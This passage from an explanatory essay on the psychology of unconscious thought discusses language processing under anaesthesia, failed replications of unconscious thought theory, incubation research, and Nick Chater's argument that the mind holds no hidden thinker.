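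Then the team played short stories. Scientific American reports that some neurons fired more for nouns and others for verbs, and that the firing pattern for "cat" was closer to the one for "dog" than to the one for "pen". The activity also contained information about the next word, much as it does in awake people. The researchers call this prediction, but neighbouring words in a story are related, so a response to the current word may carry some information about the next one even if the brain isn't predicting it.

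It is also uncertain whether the patients were unconscious in the relevant sense. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, points out that anaesthetics interfere with movement and memory. Someone who does not respond during an operation and remembers nothing afterwards may still have had experiences. Some patients dream, and *Dreaming during anaesthesia* reviews attempts to identify the accompanying brain activity. The first version of the Baylor study, by Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025), was titled *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*. The published title uses the more cautious words "plasticity" and "anesthetized".

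If the patients were unconscious, their brains could still distinguish parts of speech and related meanings. That is more than many researchers would have expected, because earlier studies, summarised in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, had found that anaesthesia disrupts the brain's predictions about sounds. Technology Networks' *Unconscious brains can still process language* notes that the result may not apply to other drugs, to sleep or to other parts of the brain. Telling a noun from a verb is also much simpler than drawing a conclusion, and a workspace theorist can easily accept that specialised brain processes handle word meanings unconsciously.

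### Sleeping on it

Ruth has seen both flats. Could unconscious processes go on comparing them while she does a crossword, and might they do it better than she could consciously? The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis thought so. According to the unconscious thought theory, which he set out with Loran Nordgren in 2006, unconscious thought can handle much more information than conscious thought. People should therefore make complicated choices better if they stop consciously thinking about them for a while.

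In his standard experiment, people read twelve statements about each of four cars, for example that it has good mileage. Some then think carefully about the cars for several minutes, while others do an unrelated puzzle. Everyone picks a car, and the correct choice is the one with the most good features. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the distracted people chose correctly, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated. The BBC reported the finding under the headline "Sleep on it, decision-makers told".

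Other researchers had mixed success in repeating the effect. Dijksterhuis and his colleagues replied in 2011 that it depends on the details, including whether the distraction is a word search or an anagram task. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) therefore ran an experiment with 399 students that followed all of the Dijksterhuis group's recommendations. Each student chose between four cars and between four flats, making one choice after deliberating and the other after a three-minute word search. In each set, the best option had nine good features out of twelve, two others had six, and the worst had three.

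Students chose the best option 61.9% of the time after the word search and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, not a significant difference. Counting only their first choices, the figures were 55.2% and 55.6%. The first-choice results were about eight times more likely if distraction had no effect than if it helped as much as the theory's supporters had found.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results, including their own. Distraction did significantly better in 12 and deliberation in four, while the other 45 showed no significant difference. The results in which distraction did better came from the smaller and less precise studies. On average, distraction had a small benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, which fell to 0.02 after a correction for small studies with the opposite result that had probably gone unpublished. The correction assumes that results should spread evenly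 on both sides of the true average, but the large experiment leads to the same conclusion without that assumption.

There is therefore no good evidence that distraction improves difficult choices. Deliberation did not improve them either, but this may not count against conscious thinking. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that most students had made up their minds while they were still reading. Those who could deliberate for as long as they liked took an average of only 23 seconds. If they are right, the experiment hardly compares two kinds of thinking, because little of either took place after the reading. The scoring is also poorly suited to a personal choice, because it counts good features but ignores how much each one matters to the person. If Ruth cared mainly about light, she could think hard and correctly choose the brightest flat, and the experimenters could still count her choice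 as wrong.

Leaving a problem after getting stuck on it is a different case, which psychologists call incubation. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described how an idea he had been missing came to him as he stepped onto a bus. Nieuwenstein and colleagues excluded 13 experiments that compared distraction with deliberation on creative tasks from their analysis, so their negative finding does not extend to incubation. In 2009 the psychologists Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod reviewed 117 studies of incubation and found that breaks help. The benefit was greater when people had to come up with many ideas than when a puzzle had a single solution. It was also greater if they had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and smaller if they did something demanding during the break.

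When a break helps someone solve a problem, unconscious work is one possible reason. But the person may instead have come back rested, picked up a chance hint, or forgotten a wrong approach that was holding her back. She may also have thought about the problem consciously for a few seconds and not remember doing so. In experiments by Ken Gilhooly and colleagues, people had to think of unusual uses for an ordinary object, and a break helped more if it came straight after the instructions than halfway through the task. People who had barely started had no wrong approach to forget, so this result favours unconscious work, although some of them may have consciously thought about the object on and off during the break.

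Such unconscious work might still be much simpler than reasoning. When someone gives up trying to remember a name and it comes to her an hour later, related memories may just have stayed active until one of them brought the name back. The same process could suggest uses for a brick, but it is harder to see how it could carry out a proof, in which each step depends on the one before.

### No hidden thinker either

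In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues that the brain makes up one conscious thought after another, with no unconscious thoughts underneath. He disagrees with the many people who doubt that the conscious mind does the thinking and assume that a cleverer unconscious mind does it instead. He would expect experiments to find no unconscious thinking when someone solves a crossword.

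Chater begins with vision. Like Dehaene, he thinks people take in far less of a scene than they feel they do. The detail seems to be in their minds because they can look again whenever they want it. He thinks people's beliefs and motives also contain less than they seem to. When someone asks Ruth why she prefers the hill, she seems to look inside herself and find a reason, but in his view she makes one up on the spot. On the explanation view, she has a real reason and may fail to report it. Chater thinks there may be no such reason to find, just as there is no fact about what a character in a novel was thinking between chapters.

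Chater describes a "cycle of thought" in which the brain settles on an interpretation of whatever it is attending to, the person becomes conscious of that interpretation, and the brain moves on to the next, several times a second. He argues that because neurons are slow, the brain has to divide a problem among huge numbers of them, and a network busy with one problem cannot work on another. He concludes that "we can manage, roughly speaking, one thought at a time", and that conscious thinking leaves no room for a second, unconscious line of thought.

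Chater accepts that complex brain activity produces each interpretation and that nobody is conscious of this activity, so he too would say that the operations on what people see are unconscious. But he denies that there are hidden thoughts. In his view, people have no unconscious mind that holds its own opinions or works on problems while they are busy with something else.

Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), in *Out With Folk Psychology, In With What?*, loved the first part of Chater's book, which attacks the idea of mental depths, but found the cycle of thought much less convincing. Blackmore tested the limit of one thought at a time on herself. While brushing her teeth and thinking about internet memes, she thought that her two minutes must be nearly up and turned on the tap, apparently without interrupting her thoughts about memes. On a walk across a moor, she was counting her steps and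 wondering whether two thoughts at once were possible when she noticed that "The Holly and the Ivy" had been going through her head.

Chater could say that she was switching quickly between thoughts, and she admits that she could not have detected this. But Blackmore and Troscianko also suggest that introspection might favour his view because asking yourself how many thoughts you are having may combine several into one, so that the answer is always "one".

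Their more serious objection is that Chater's argument is circular. People can find their way along a path while talking, which takes a good deal of processing. Chater says that this processing does not count as interpretation because it is automatic and the walker is not attending to it. But if only attended processing counts as interpretation, then it is true by definition that people interpret only what they attend to. His claim that there is no background thinking then means only that there is no *clever* background thinking, and he needs an independent way to say what is clever. They also complain that he sometimes treats attention, interpretation and consciousness as the same thing and sometimes as causes of one another.

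The recordings under anaesthetic make this problem more pressing. If the patients were unconscious and their neurons still responded differently to related and unrelated meanings, some interpretation took place without conscious thought. Sorting words by meaning seems closer to interpretation than walking does, though Chater could call both automatic.

The argument from the brain's structure also has a gap. Even if no network can work on two problems at once, two problems might need different networks. Comparing flats and doing a word search probably both rely heavily on the same systems for language and memory, but walking may not. How much people can do unconsciously would then depend on what else they are doing.

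Chater also has to explain why people's improvised answers are so consistent. Morris's participants chose between homes in much the same way a hundred times, as if they had lasting preferences. Chater argues that each thought leaves traces that shape later ones, much as water cuts channels when it runs downhill. Blackmore and Troscianko think this brings back the unconscious mental depths that he rejects. If Ruth's past experience of sunny rooms has left a trace that reliably draws her to the brighter flat, it is hard to say how that trace differs from an unconscious preference for light. Chater can reply that a trace is not a thought, and that it has no influence until she is considering a flat.

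Blackmore and Troscianko think he could drop the claim that we have only one thought at a time and keep the rest of his view. Several networks might be active at once without forming a hidden mind with its own plans.

Chater's view supports the thinker claim more than it first appears to. He denies that Ruth can learn by introspection why she chose the hill, and he thinks that processes she cannot observe produce each of her thoughts. But if there is no unconscious thinker as well, her conscious thoughts about the light, the rent and the walk home in January are the only deliberation about the flat.
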